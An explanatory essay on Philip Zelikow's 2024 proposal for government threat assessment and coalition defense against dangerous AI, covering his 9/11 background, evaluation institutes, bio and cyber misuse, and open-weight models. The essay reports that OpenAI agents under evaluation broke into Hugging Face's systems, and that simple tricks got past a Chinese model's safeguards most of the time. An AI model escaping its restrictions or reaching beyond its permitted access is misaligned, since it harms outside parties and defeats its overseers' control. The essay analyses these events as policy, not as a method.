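# Philip Zelikow on threat assessment and coalition defense against dangerous AI

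## Zelikow's career and the origins of the 2024 report

Philip Zelikow (born 1954) is an American historian, lawyer and former diplomat who directed the staff of the 9/11 Commission, the national inquiry into the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. He is also the lead author of *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), an essay arguing that democratic governments must find out for themselves what enemies could do with the most advanced AI, and must prepare defenses together with close allies and private companies. The essay is a plan for organizing governments and reports no experiments. Much of it is easier to follow with some knowledge of Zelikow's work over the previous quarter century.

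Zelikow began as a trial lawyer in Houston. In the Miller Center's *Interview 1 with Philip Zelikow* (2019), an oral history from 2010, he describes criminal defense and civil rights work, including a suit on behalf of Vietnamese shrimpers whom the Ku Klux Klan was harassing on the Texas coast. He went back to graduate school, where he studied how democracies fight internal wars without giving up democratic values, and joined the Foreign Service in 1985. His first posting was to the Vienna talks on conventional forces in Europe. In 1989 he moved to the staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign policy, and worked on German reunification. He then taught at Harvard for seven years and held a chair in history at the University of Virginia for twenty-five years. With the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, he wrote the second edition of *Essence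 of Decision*, a study of how governments made decisions during the Cuban missile crisis.

Zelikow became executive director of the 9/11 Commission in January 2003. Relatives of the victims objected because he had served on President George W. Bush's transition team. He recused himself from the part of the inquiry that dealt with the transition, and the Commission's Republican chair and Democratic vice-chair defended him. He later led the Covid Crisis Group, whose physicians, scientists and former officials published *Lessons from the Covid War* in 2023. In *Foreign Affairs* in early 2024, he criticized the government's pandemic playbook for containing no plays, meaning that it described what officials should do but not how to do it.

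Zelikow acted on that complaint in 2024 by launching the Workshops on Urgent Security Choices at the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University. He included a security agenda for AI among the choices to consider. The workshops take up only decisions that may arise within a year or two, and Hoover describes their purpose as working out the "how" of policy as well as the "what". This short horizon explains why the AI essay mentions 2025 so often. Zelikow and his coauthors wanted a large effort under way within twelve months, and they were writing for a Trump administration that had not yet taken office.

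### How the essay came about

In November 2023 Zelikow and his co-authors attended the first international AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park. The summit helped launch the AI safety institutes (AISIs), public bodies that test advanced models. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Zelikow and his colleagues admire the institutes as quick and clever improvisations, and treat them as the start of something much larger.

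Some of the essay's ideas were first discussed in Colorado in July 2024. According to the Aspen Strategy Group's *ASG Summer Workshop 2024* (2024), more than fifty members and guests of the group, a foreign policy forum, spent four days on national security in the age of AI, with sessions on energy supply, defense purchasing and unmanned weapons. In a paper published by the Aspen Institute that October, Allison (2024) concluded that people thinking about AI at the frontier are confused, but no more so than their predecessors at the start of the nuclear era. Zelikow also often draws on nuclear history when he talks about AI.

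Zelikow and his co-authors then showed drafts to officials in several governments and to representatives of leading AI companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who chairs the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, read the draft several times. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the RAND Corporation, which two of the co-authors head, sponsored further meetings. These early readers were well informed but not disinterested, since the plan would make the leading companies indispensable partners of government.

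The essay does not specify who wrote which parts, but its authors had different backgrounds. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, is a lawyer and former judge, and the essay discusses liability and legal authority at length. He also sat on the board of Inflection AI. Eric Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and had led the National Security Commission on AI. Its 2021 report recommended limits on the use of AI in decisions about nuclear weapons, as ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* recounts. In the Hoover Institution's announcement of the essay, Schmidt called American complacency about the country's lead in AI dangerous. Jason Matheny, president of RAND, had directed the agency that funds advanced research for American intelligence and had worked on technology policy in the White House. Zelikow contributed the history and his experience with commissions.

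### The argument and its terms

In a Hoover interview with Jonathan Movroydis from about the start of 2025, Zelikow sorted the security questions about AI into three "buckets". One covers military uses, such as finding targets, and the rules for autonomous weapons; the essay leaves these aside because many people already work on them. Another covers the safety of private products such as large language models, which becomes a security matter once a product could help someone kill thousands of people. The last covers what enemies could do with the most advanced AI. States such as China, for example, might design their own models, train them on data such as satellite telemetry, and use them for purposes no company has in mind. The essay argues that governments have begun to test private products but have hardly begun to study what enemies might build. It argues that companies will not do that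 work, because it earns no profit and depends on secret intelligence, so the United States and its closest allies must develop the ability themselves, with the companies' help, before someone surprises them.

The essay's vocabulary follows from this division. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Product evaluation means testing a company's own model for dangerous capabilities. Threat assessment means government work to learn what enemies, criminals or a misaligned model (one whose aims depart from those of its makers) could do with advanced AI. Assessors can't rely on asking a model what it is capable of, so they use capability elicitation, which means deliberately drawing out the most it can do, including after further training. They want to prevent strategic surprise, a hostile capability that appears before a government has understood or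 prepared for it. Countermeasures are the defenses that follow once assessors have identified a threat. Coalition defense means doing all this jointly within a small group of trusted allied governments. In the essay, this group sits inside two wider circles of cooperation.

Two further terms come from mountaineering. The "summit" is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Zelikow and colleagues define as AI that reaches or begins to exceed the upper limits of human ability in all or most cognitive fields. The "base camp" is the minimum government capacity to evaluate the worst dangers and to prompt countermeasures. They decline to say how near the summit is or whether governments should try to reach it, but they want the base camp in either case. They list two threats that governments must evaluate. The first is deliberate use by hostile people and states, and the second is loss of control,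 in which a highly capable model acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop. A separate chapter covers models with open weights, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

Some scientists fear AI that escapes control and others dismiss the fear, and Zelikow told Movroydis that his group does not know who is right. He said a ban on research would probably be futile, so a government that leaves the research free had better be able to evaluate the risks and counter them. This reasoning has the merit of not depending on a forecast, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks that evaluation will come too late to help or that the dangers are too speculative to justify the expense.

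Zelikow has said little about AI in public under his own name. *Artificial Intelligence* (Zelikow, 2024), a short Hoover video from August 2024, focuses on the technology's promise and the risk that countries such as Russia, North Korea and Iran might weaponize it. He appears to have published nothing substantial on AI since the interview. To understand the thinking behind the essay, one has to go back to his earlier work on surprise.

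### "Catastrophic Terrorism", 1998

Three years before the September 11 attacks, Carter, Deutch and Zelikow (1998) warned in *Catastrophic Terrorism* that terrorists might soon obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and kill thousands or tens of thousands of people. Ashton Carter was a former assistant secretary of defense, and John Deutch was a former head of the CIA. Their *Foreign Affairs* article condensed nine months of meetings among faculty from four universities. According to the Catastrophic Terrorism Study Group, Carter and Deutch co-chaired the meetings and Zelikow was project director. His preferences show early in a memo to the members, *Plan for Meeting on January 28*, in which Zelikow (1998) reminded them that they would concentrate on policy responses and not on the threat.

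What worried the three authors was the way American government divided its work. National security agencies look for threats before they arise; law enforcement mostly reacts to crimes, under rules that protect citizens. A terrorist plot that crossed the border between foreign and domestic affairs could fall between the two. They gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had used the same gas on civilians nearly a year earlier, and Japanese newspapers had reported it, yet Washington remained unaware. To close such gaps Carter and colleagues proposed, among other things:

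- a National Terrorism Intelligence Center, inside the FBI but under a committee that the director of central intelligence would chair, with access to both foreign intelligence and police data and no power of arrest;
- an international agreement to make the development or possession of weapons of mass destruction a crime that any country could prosecute, as with piracy;
- a nonprofit National Information Assurance Institute, where companies could have their computer defenses examined in confidence;
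- two small planning offices for catastrophic attacks, one in the Pentagon for military and covert strikes and one in a military command for prevention and the aftermath;
- a council to coordinate purchases of vaccines, detectors and other equipment, for which nearly two dozen agencies were issuing separate shopping lists.

The institute for computer security is the closest precedent for the AI proposal. The three authors reasoned that a neutral intermediary was needed because companies would not tell competitors about their weaknesses and distrusted heavy-handed officials, while government could not do the job without them. The 2024 essay proposes a public intermediary with much the same task, working inside and outside the frontier companies while protecting their intellectual property. The means of enforcement are also similar. In 1998 the three authors looked to insurance ratings to spread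 good practice without regulation, and in 2024 Zelikow and colleagues look to voluntary guidance that courts could use when deciding who is liable for a dangerous product.

Not everyone found the warning persuasive. The New York Review of Books described the article as going much further than the defense secretary of the day in dramatizing threats. Inside the CIA the former head of analysis at the Counterterrorist Center wrote, a few months before September 2001, that it would be a mistake to redefine counterterrorism around "catastrophic" or "grand" terrorism. (Zelikow's memo had addressed the members of a study group on "Grand Terrorism".)

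The article was right about the scale of the danger and the politics that would follow, predicting wider surveillance, the detention of suspects and further violence. But it missed the method. The hijackers of 2001 carried no weapon of mass destruction, and the article mentions airplane hijacking only as a legal precedent. A warning can be right in general but wrong about the weapon, which is a reason to be careful with any short list of AI dangers. The 2024 report names biological and cyber risks and adds "other kinds of strategic surprise", which allows for dangers not on the list but does not identify them.

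### The 9/11 Commission's four steps

In *Foresight-and Hindsight*, the chapter of its 2004 report on the government's performance, the 9/11 Commission found failures in imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The chapter is the work of the whole Commission, whose staff Zelikow ran.

"Failure of imagination" has since become a stock phrase, but it is slightly misleading, because people in government had imagined such an attack. In 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a Learjet with explosives and flew it toward Washington. A year later, intelligence analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a suicide hijacking among their scenarios but judged it unlikely because it would leave no chance to bargain for prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner crashed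 into the Pentagon, but dropped it as too unrealistic. The 9/11 Commission found no routine for testing such ideas and acting on them, and it wanted to make imagination a bureaucratic habit.

After Pearl Harbor, American intelligence spent decades developing methods against surprise attack, chiefly with the Soviet Union in mind. The Commission reduced these methods to four steps and concluded that, against al Qaeda, they "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". The one important exception was analysis of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the dangers that the 1998 article had focused on.

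The AI essay and the Hoover interview draw their comparisons with nuclear fission, the viruses scientists grow to make vaccines, and the oil, telecommunications and aerospace industries. Neither mentions September 11, so the following parallel is an inference from the texts, not a claim by Zelikow or his co-authors.

| Step against surprise attack | What the 9/11 Commission found | What the 2024 essay proposes for AI |
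|---|---|---|
| Imagine how an attack might come | The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did not analyze, from the enemy's side, how to use an aircraft as a weapon. | Evaluators make the most advanced models explore what enemies could train or manipulate them to do. |
| Identify telltale signs | The Center drew up no list of signs, such as suspected terrorists learning to fly large jets. | By developing dangerous capabilities themselves, researchers learn to recognize when others are doing so. |
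| Collect intelligence on those signs | No one set agencies to watch for them, so the arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui, a suspicious student at a Minnesota flight school, had no effect on warning. | The signs guide intelligence collection and prompt warnings. |
| Adopt defenses | Neither intelligence nor aviation experts analyzed the layers of defense around aircraft as a system. | The people who study the threats guide work on countermeasures, which will probably need advanced AI as well. |

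The fit is closest on signs and collection, where even the terms "indicators" and "warning" are the same. The wording may come from Zelikow, or it may only be standard in intelligence work, where Matheny would use it too. It is also uncertain how much the four steps would have achieved in 2001. The Commission believed that analysts looking from the enemy's side would soon have seen that al Qaeda's main difficulty was finding a suicide attacker able to fly a large jet. But Clarke testified that a warning of suicide hijackings would have been one more theory among tens of thousands of threat reports.

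Others have since explicitly connected September 11 with AI. Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency from 2021 to 2025, applied the Commission's phrase to incidents from the summer of 2026 in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). In one of them, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and OpenAI took several days to realize that the agents were its own. Easterly wants a weekly council of company experts and intelligence officials to consider the most dangerous plausible reading of such signals. *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* (Morgan, 2026) reports a similar worry from the Stanford intelligence scholar Amy Zegart, who sees blind spots that could expose the United States to a technological "Pearl Harbor". Easterly's example involves an American company's models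 escaping their restrictions, whereas the 2024 essay puts hostile governments first.

A more basic difference between hijackings and AI is that the government could think through a hijacking with little more than a few analysts and a pilot to advise them, and it already had most of the clues in its files. To think through a hostile use of frontier AI, it needs scarce computing power, models it does not own, and specialists whom companies can pay more.

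## How governments would assess the threats

Zelikow and colleagues give governments three defensive missions, in order: assess the threats, create countermeasures, and prepare society for dangers that arrive anyway. One or more lead institutions would carry out the most sensitive assessments, and their findings would guide much of the other work. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes were the obvious candidates. A presidential memorandum that October had made the American institute a hub for security evaluations, able to do classified work with the national security agencies. Zelikow and his co-authors suspected that the British institute was further along in doing such work.

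The work on countermeasures may need both advanced AI and data that only governments hold, such as classified intelligence, police records and telemetry. A government would then have to combine its secret data with a company's very expensive model, or use the data to fine-tune the model (train it further).

Zelikow and colleagues give preparedness two short paragraphs. They warn that the United States is badly placed against biological dangers and that AI will help less skilled hackers, but they name no measure, agency or budget. That is a serious gap, because preparedness is the only one of the three missions that still helps when assessors have missed something, which Zelikow and colleagues expect to happen. They quote the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg on how little the computer's inventors expected of it, and conclude that governments should begin with many more experiments on how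 people could use or misuse existing models.

### Testing the companies' products

Product evaluation had begun on a small scale by 2024. In at least three cases, a company had let outsiders test a frontier model before release. Zelikow and his colleagues want such testing to meet four objectives.

Evaluators should weigh a product's risks against its usefulness. They have to test more than the intended uses, because people will misuse the product. Societies kept railroads, electric power and aircraft even though they killed many people, so a list of dangers isn't enough to decide whether to allow a product. Evaluators describe the risks, and elected governments decide how to balance them against the benefits.

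Evaluators should also judge how far a company can manage the risks through model design, training data or limits on use. Zelikow and colleagues expect these methods to improve with practice and see no reason to wait for better ones. They are interested in chips with built-in limits on misuse, which may be hard to get around because expensive hardware is hard to replace, but they admit that this research has barely started.

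An institute with no power to punish anyone could gain some influence through the third objective, guidance that companies can follow. When a dangerous product injures people, an American court may ask whether the maker was negligent or whether the product was unreasonably dangerous. Either way, the court usually compares the product's risk with its utility and asks what precautions were available. Judges will find this difficult with AI models, whose workings can puzzle even their makers, and early rulings may conflict. In such cases courts often rely on expert analyses and industry standards, even when these are not binding. If an institute published a finding that a model's catastrophic risks far outweighed its likely benefits, a company that sold the model anyway would be exposed to claims that Zelikow and colleagues think could bankrupt even the largest firms.

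The same mechanism can protect a company that follows an institute's published good practices, because the company can cite its compliance as evidence of reasonable conduct. Zelikow and colleagues call this a safe harbor. They would create it through guidelines rather than federal statute, because state law mostly governs liability for injuries in the United States. Voluntary guidance would come first, then international norms and safe harbors, and finally formal technical standards, as the research matures.

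The scheme's main attraction is that it needs little new legislation. But the testing is voluntary, and while a company that expects a good report will welcome the testers, one that expects a bad report has a new reason to keep them out. Liability also deters a company only up to what the company is worth, and an attack that killed many thousands of people could cost far more than that.

The last objective is independence. Companies "should not grade their own homework", but a handful of them employ most of the people who know how to do the assessments. Zelikow and colleagues want the institutes to be able to judge the quality of the companies' work, reach their own conclusions and explain these to the public, with help from nonprofit testers such as Apollo Research and METR. The institutes would not have to repeat every costly test. This independence is limited, because a reviewer can catch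 a badly run test but may not notice that a test is missing.

### Building dangerous models in order to defend against them

Even excellent product evaluation would leave most of an enemy's options unexamined. Companies test the models they intend to sell, but a hostile government could build a different model and train it on military, criminal or behavioral data. Companies have neither the profit motive nor the secret intelligence to investigate such models. In 2024 governments had the intelligence but lacked the technical teams and computing infrastructure, though Zelikow and his colleagues saw signs of a build-up at two American national laboratories, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore.

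Zelikow and his co-authors expect a major part of threat assessment to involve models "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm". This is the most contested step in their plan. They call it morally challenging but defend it on practical grounds, arguing that people who have built such a model know what a defense has to stop and what signs would reveal a rival's effort.

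The supporting analogy comes from biology. Vaccine researchers work with dangerous pathogens, and sometimes develop them, in costly laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4, the two strictest. Zelikow made the point more strongly to Movroydis, saying that scientists have to develop the virus to develop a vaccine for it.

The comparison holds in one respect. Nobody can design a defense against an attack they do not understand, and some attacks are hard to understand on paper. In other respects it is weaker:

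- Most vaccine work starts from a germ that already infects people. A hostile model may not exist anywhere until the defenders build it, which makes the project more like research that deliberately makes pathogens more dangerous. Zelikow and colleagues themselves describe attempts to improve oversight of highly risky research as disappointing, even in the United States.
- The defenders may build the wrong model. They would be guessing at a rival's design and data, and a countermeasure to the guess may do nothing against the real thing.
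- A vaccine protects people once they have received it. Knowing exactly how an AI-assisted attack works does not guarantee that any affordable defense exists.
- A thief who steals a model leaves the original in place and can copy the stolen one without limit. A leak would hand an enemy the very tool that the laboratory was trying to anticipate.

A rival that discovers a secret American program for training harmful models may not believe it is defensive, and may start or speed up its own.

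Zelikow and colleagues call for the strictest security to guard against leaks and accidents. They propose that governments regulate the evaluation work itself, as they regulate work on the most dangerous biohazards. They use a standard from the RAND Corporation, whose researchers grade the security of AI models by the attackers it should stop. A site at Security Level 4 (SL4) should withstand most routine operations by the world's leading state hackers, and one at Security Level 5 (SL5) should withstand most of the operations to which the most capable states give top priority. A RAND draft from November 2024 concluded that SL5 will probably be necessary and "does not seem feasible without significant government assistance".

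The reply is reasonable as a condition, but the timing is a problem. The essay calls for a massive effort to start at once, when SL5 did not exist, and it still did not exist by the spring of 2026. In *After Mythos*, a memo of policy advice to the White House, Rosen and Covino described most frontier companies as vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. They proposed a small pilot project just to learn whether advanced protection for running models was feasible and what it would cost. Until a government has an SL5 facility, the case for building the most harmful models is hard to accept on the essay's own terms.

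Strict security against theft also does not prevent accidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while they were being tested, although no outsider had stolen anything. A laboratory that trained models to do harm would have to guard against its own experiments at least as carefully as against spies.

### Loss of control and the base camp

The other threat that Zelikow and colleagues want governments to assess is loss of control, and the Hugging Face incident is a small example of it. They describe this threat in a sentence and say almost nothing about how to test for it. Their answer is the base camp, which they want in place no matter how near AGI is. They think it is too early to say whether governments should own, guide or sponsor the attempt to reach AGI. Defenders might need to push toward AGI themselves, or it might be enough to follow others.

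This restraint about AGI is not entirely neutral, because the assessors are supposed to work with the most advanced models that anyone has made or could make. As companies and rival states advance, the assessors have to keep up, so a government that did this seriously would end up close to AGI without having decided to pursue it. The agnosticism also gives no guidance on how to divide a budget. Someone who expects AGI within two years would spend first on securing laboratories and testing for loss of control, while someone who expects it in thirty would spend on defenses against cyberattacks and biological threats.

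This restraint is hardest to square with a passage about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems and so speed up progress toward AGI. Zelikow and colleagues wrote that a meaningful form of this "could happen in 2025". They suggested that governments develop a playbook of options and gain enough access to the most advanced models to decide when to take "extraordinary measures" to secure them. Saying that something "could" happen is not a forecast, but a warning about the coming year is still a view about imminence, and much of the plan's urgency comes from it. The plan also leaves open what the extraordinary measures would be, who would order them and on what evidence, although Zelikow himself had criticized the government's pandemic plans for lacking specific actions.

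Governments have been slow to get the access that such decisions require. Companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, and a self-improving system would probably appear first among these internal models. Rosen and Covino pointed out that existing testing agreements seem to cover only models that companies plan to release. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, proposed that the president survey the laboratories every quarter about their internal models, under a law that already allows the government to question companies about industrial capacity. Officials would learn from the survey when they needed a playbook.

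### An objection from safety engineering

Khlaaf and West (2025) raise a different objection, to the tests themselves. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organizations use the vocabulary of safety engineering without its substance. In safety engineering, society first decides how much harm it will tolerate from a technology, and engineers must then show that a given system stays below that limit. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. At the highest of the four safety levels that Khlaaf and West list, a protective system may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

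Khlaaf and West say AI developers offer nothing comparable. Companies promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a probability, and they test general capabilities instead of a system's performance in a specific job. Khlaaf and West fear that armed forces, under pressure from a supposed arms race with China, will accept these tests as proof of safety, and that the lower standard will spread to civilian infrastructure. They include Britain's AI Security Institute among the bodies that have tested capabilities in this way.

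Khlaaf and West's criticism does not directly address the Hoover essay, which they never cite, although they do cite an opinion article by Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt among the arguments they oppose. They mainly discuss the military's own use of AI, which Zelikow and his colleagues set aside. Both groups agree that experts should measure risks and that democratic institutions should decide which ones to accept.

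Still, the objection does count against the safe harbors. If courts treat an institute's guidance as the measure of reasonable conduct, the institute will in practice have set a threshold of acceptable risk, without a legislature voting on it or anyone stating it as a number. The objection is much weaker against the study of enemy capabilities. A failure rate matters to an army checking whether its own targeting software is reliable, but an intelligence service wants to know whether a hostile model could do something at all. Khlaaf and West also treat many dangerous capabilities as speculative, a view that is now outdated, since by the following spring Anthropic had judged the cyber capabilities of its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for public release.

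### What the United States and Britain have built since

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on national security and foreign systems. Zelikow had feared that the Trump administration might discard the US institute's skills along with regulations it disliked, but it did not. In September CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable than leading American models and easier for attackers to hijack. CAISI was assessing a rival country's technology, as the essay had urged, but it tested models that anyone could obtain. This work is closer to product evaluation than to working out what China might build in secret.

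CAISI remained small. Rosen and Covino judged that it lacked the legal authority and resources for its mission, and asked that it receive at least $84 million a year. They also wanted its testing to extend to loss of control and the automation of AI research, the two subjects the base camp would most need to cover.

The largest American step was the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release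 it to other trusted partners. Their participation is voluntary, and the order may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval before release. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days. Trump canceled the signing of that version because he did not want to get in the way of the American lead in AI, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

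The order covers parts of all three missions, but only within cybersecurity. The benchmarks are a form of threat assessment. As a countermeasure, a clearinghouse under the Treasury coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs, with the companies' voluntary help. Help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities counts as preparedness, and is more concrete than anything the essay offers on that mission. The testing does not cover biological risks or loss of control.

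The order also provides for less openness and independence than the essay did. Zelikow and colleagues counted on published analyses to shape the courts' idea of reasonable conduct, and a court can hardly use a threshold it is not allowed to see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which do not depend on the developers for money, check the assessments. These centers already have secure facilities and cleared relationships with the agencies, so the added delay should be manageable.

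Three days after the order, Trump signed a separate memorandum on AI in national security, which CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* identifies as NSPM-11. It replaced the October 2024 memorandum that Zelikow and colleagues had built on. According to CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies*, officials must draw up a roadmap for high-security AI computing facilities and a test range for national security uses. A base camp would need both. The roadmap requirement came eighteen months after the essay asked for massive action in 2025, which suggests that progress has been slow.

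In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). At its first official meeting on October 15, the members adopted a charter that gives them until February 2027 to decide how government should handle AI, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). They commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", a broader list than the June order's. They also planned a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents to the government. They discussed no new laws or rules. On December 3 the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of an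 earlier nonbinding accord, including one to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

Auditors and incident reports would give officials a better view of American companies. In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that overseeing the most advanced models is getting more difficult. None of these public measures commits the American or British government to training models as an enemy might. An agency doing so would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of any announcement is weak evidence that the work has not begun.

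## Biological and cyber misuse, and models anyone can download

Zelikow and colleagues warn about AI combined with biotechnology, more productive hackers, and hostile states or groups that train their own models, but they do not estimate how large or how near these dangers are. Researchers have since made some progress on such estimates, more for hacking than for biology.

### Biological assistance

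In his interview with Movroydis, Zelikow illustrated the biological danger with the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which AI scientists shared for work on proteins. He took the prize as a sign that AI can help invent new biology while the world's biodefenses are "pretty tattered". This worry is mainly about skilled people using specialized tools, whereas most public testing has looked at whether a chatbot could coach a beginner.

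The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than thirty countries and organizations, found mixed evidence on whether AI models help beginners make weapons. One OpenAI model beat 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, and several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help beginners make weapons. But a high test score doesn't show that a model can help someone make a weapon. Testing this directly could break security laws or treaties, so researchers use harmless stand-in tasks.

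The largest public trial of this kind took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

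So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, and other measures favored the AI group. In that group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, though chance could explain the difference. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

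Results are very different for work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices using AI with novices using only the internet on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. The most likely explanation is that laboratory work takes manual skill as well as good advice. That barrier is real, but Hong's trial tested it with models that are now more than a year old.

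Specialized biological AI tools are closer to Zelikow's worry. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools, of which only 3 percent had any safeguards. In another study, 23 percent of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and more than 60 percent of those were fully open source. Researchers have used one such model to design a heavily modified virus, although it infects bacteria, not people. None of these findings measures how much the tools would help a hostile state, which already has trained biologists.

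### Hacking

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI in cyberattacks. Underground markets sold ready-made AI tools that reduced the skill needed for an attack, and one company had caught attackers who automated 80 to 90 percent of the work of an intrusion. Bengio and colleagues knew of no fully automated real-world attack, and could not tell whether AI had made attacks more frequent or more severe overall.

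Capabilities advanced within two months. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws and build working attacks on them with little human help. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and that it completed every step in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders.

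Anthropic held the model back from general release and, through a program called Project Glasswing, gave it first to selected organizations so they could repair their software. Mosk used public records of about 177,000 software flaws to compare 13 large American participants with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled their flaw disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds from 1.4 percent.

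The exploited share fell only because the total number of disclosed flaws grew, while the number exploited did not change. The result is also limited because Anthropic chose the participants, and because a fix protects users only after they install it. Still, the study suggests that a surge in disclosures need not give attackers new targets. It also supports the essay's claim that people who encounter a dangerous capability early can use the time to build defenses.

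The head start was short. In September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, could also build complete attacks unaided. Simple tricks got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the American institute CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security firm Irregular saw it complete 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

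The claim that criminals will train their own models has the weakest evidence. The criminal cases that Bengio and colleagues describe involve models that someone else built. So does Zelikow and his co-authors' own example, in which altered copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, were circulating on the dark web to help people write malicious code. Using an existing model is far cheaper than training one, so criminals have little reason to train their own as long as good models are free to download.

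### The presumption against release

Zelikow and colleagues therefore want independent evaluation before a developer releases the weights of a frontier model, and a presumption against release without it. They give six reasons:

- Rival armed forces use American open models. They write that China's military was using Llama 3 in 2024.
- Nobody can monitor misuse well. A company that hosts a model can watch for suspicious users and learn from them, but it cannot see what people do on their own computers.
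- Users can easily remove a model's safeguards.
- They can also fine-tune the model on harmful material, for instance to turn it into a better tutor for someone planning a biological attack.
- Release is irreversible, even if someone discovers a danger the next day.
- Later techniques can make the model more capable than it was when evaluators tested it.

Bengio and colleagues confirm the points about monitoring, safeguards and irreversibility. The point about malicious fine-tuning is less settled. Before releasing open models in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of them for harmful tasks and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high risk. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, though this may weaken some useful abilities. The essay's example of later gains is OpenAI's o1. It shows that further training can add a great deal, but OpenAI did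 that training itself and never published the model's weights.

A larger difficulty is that a rule limited to "frontier" models might cover only the most capable models of the day. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 where the best closed models stood half a year earlier. Such a rule might not cover it, although it can do much of what persuaded Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April. A threshold based on a particular dangerous ability would work better than one based on how a model ranks against others.

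Zelikow and colleagues also describe an indirect harm. Freely available model weights let a rival build advanced systems faster and more cheaply, which undercuts export controls. The companies that publish the weights have little reason to mind, since they sell mostly in free societies. Zelikow and colleagues also worry that, because open and closed developers compete for investment, one side could lose its funding, and governments could then lose capabilities that they need for threat assessment and cannot afford to build themselves.

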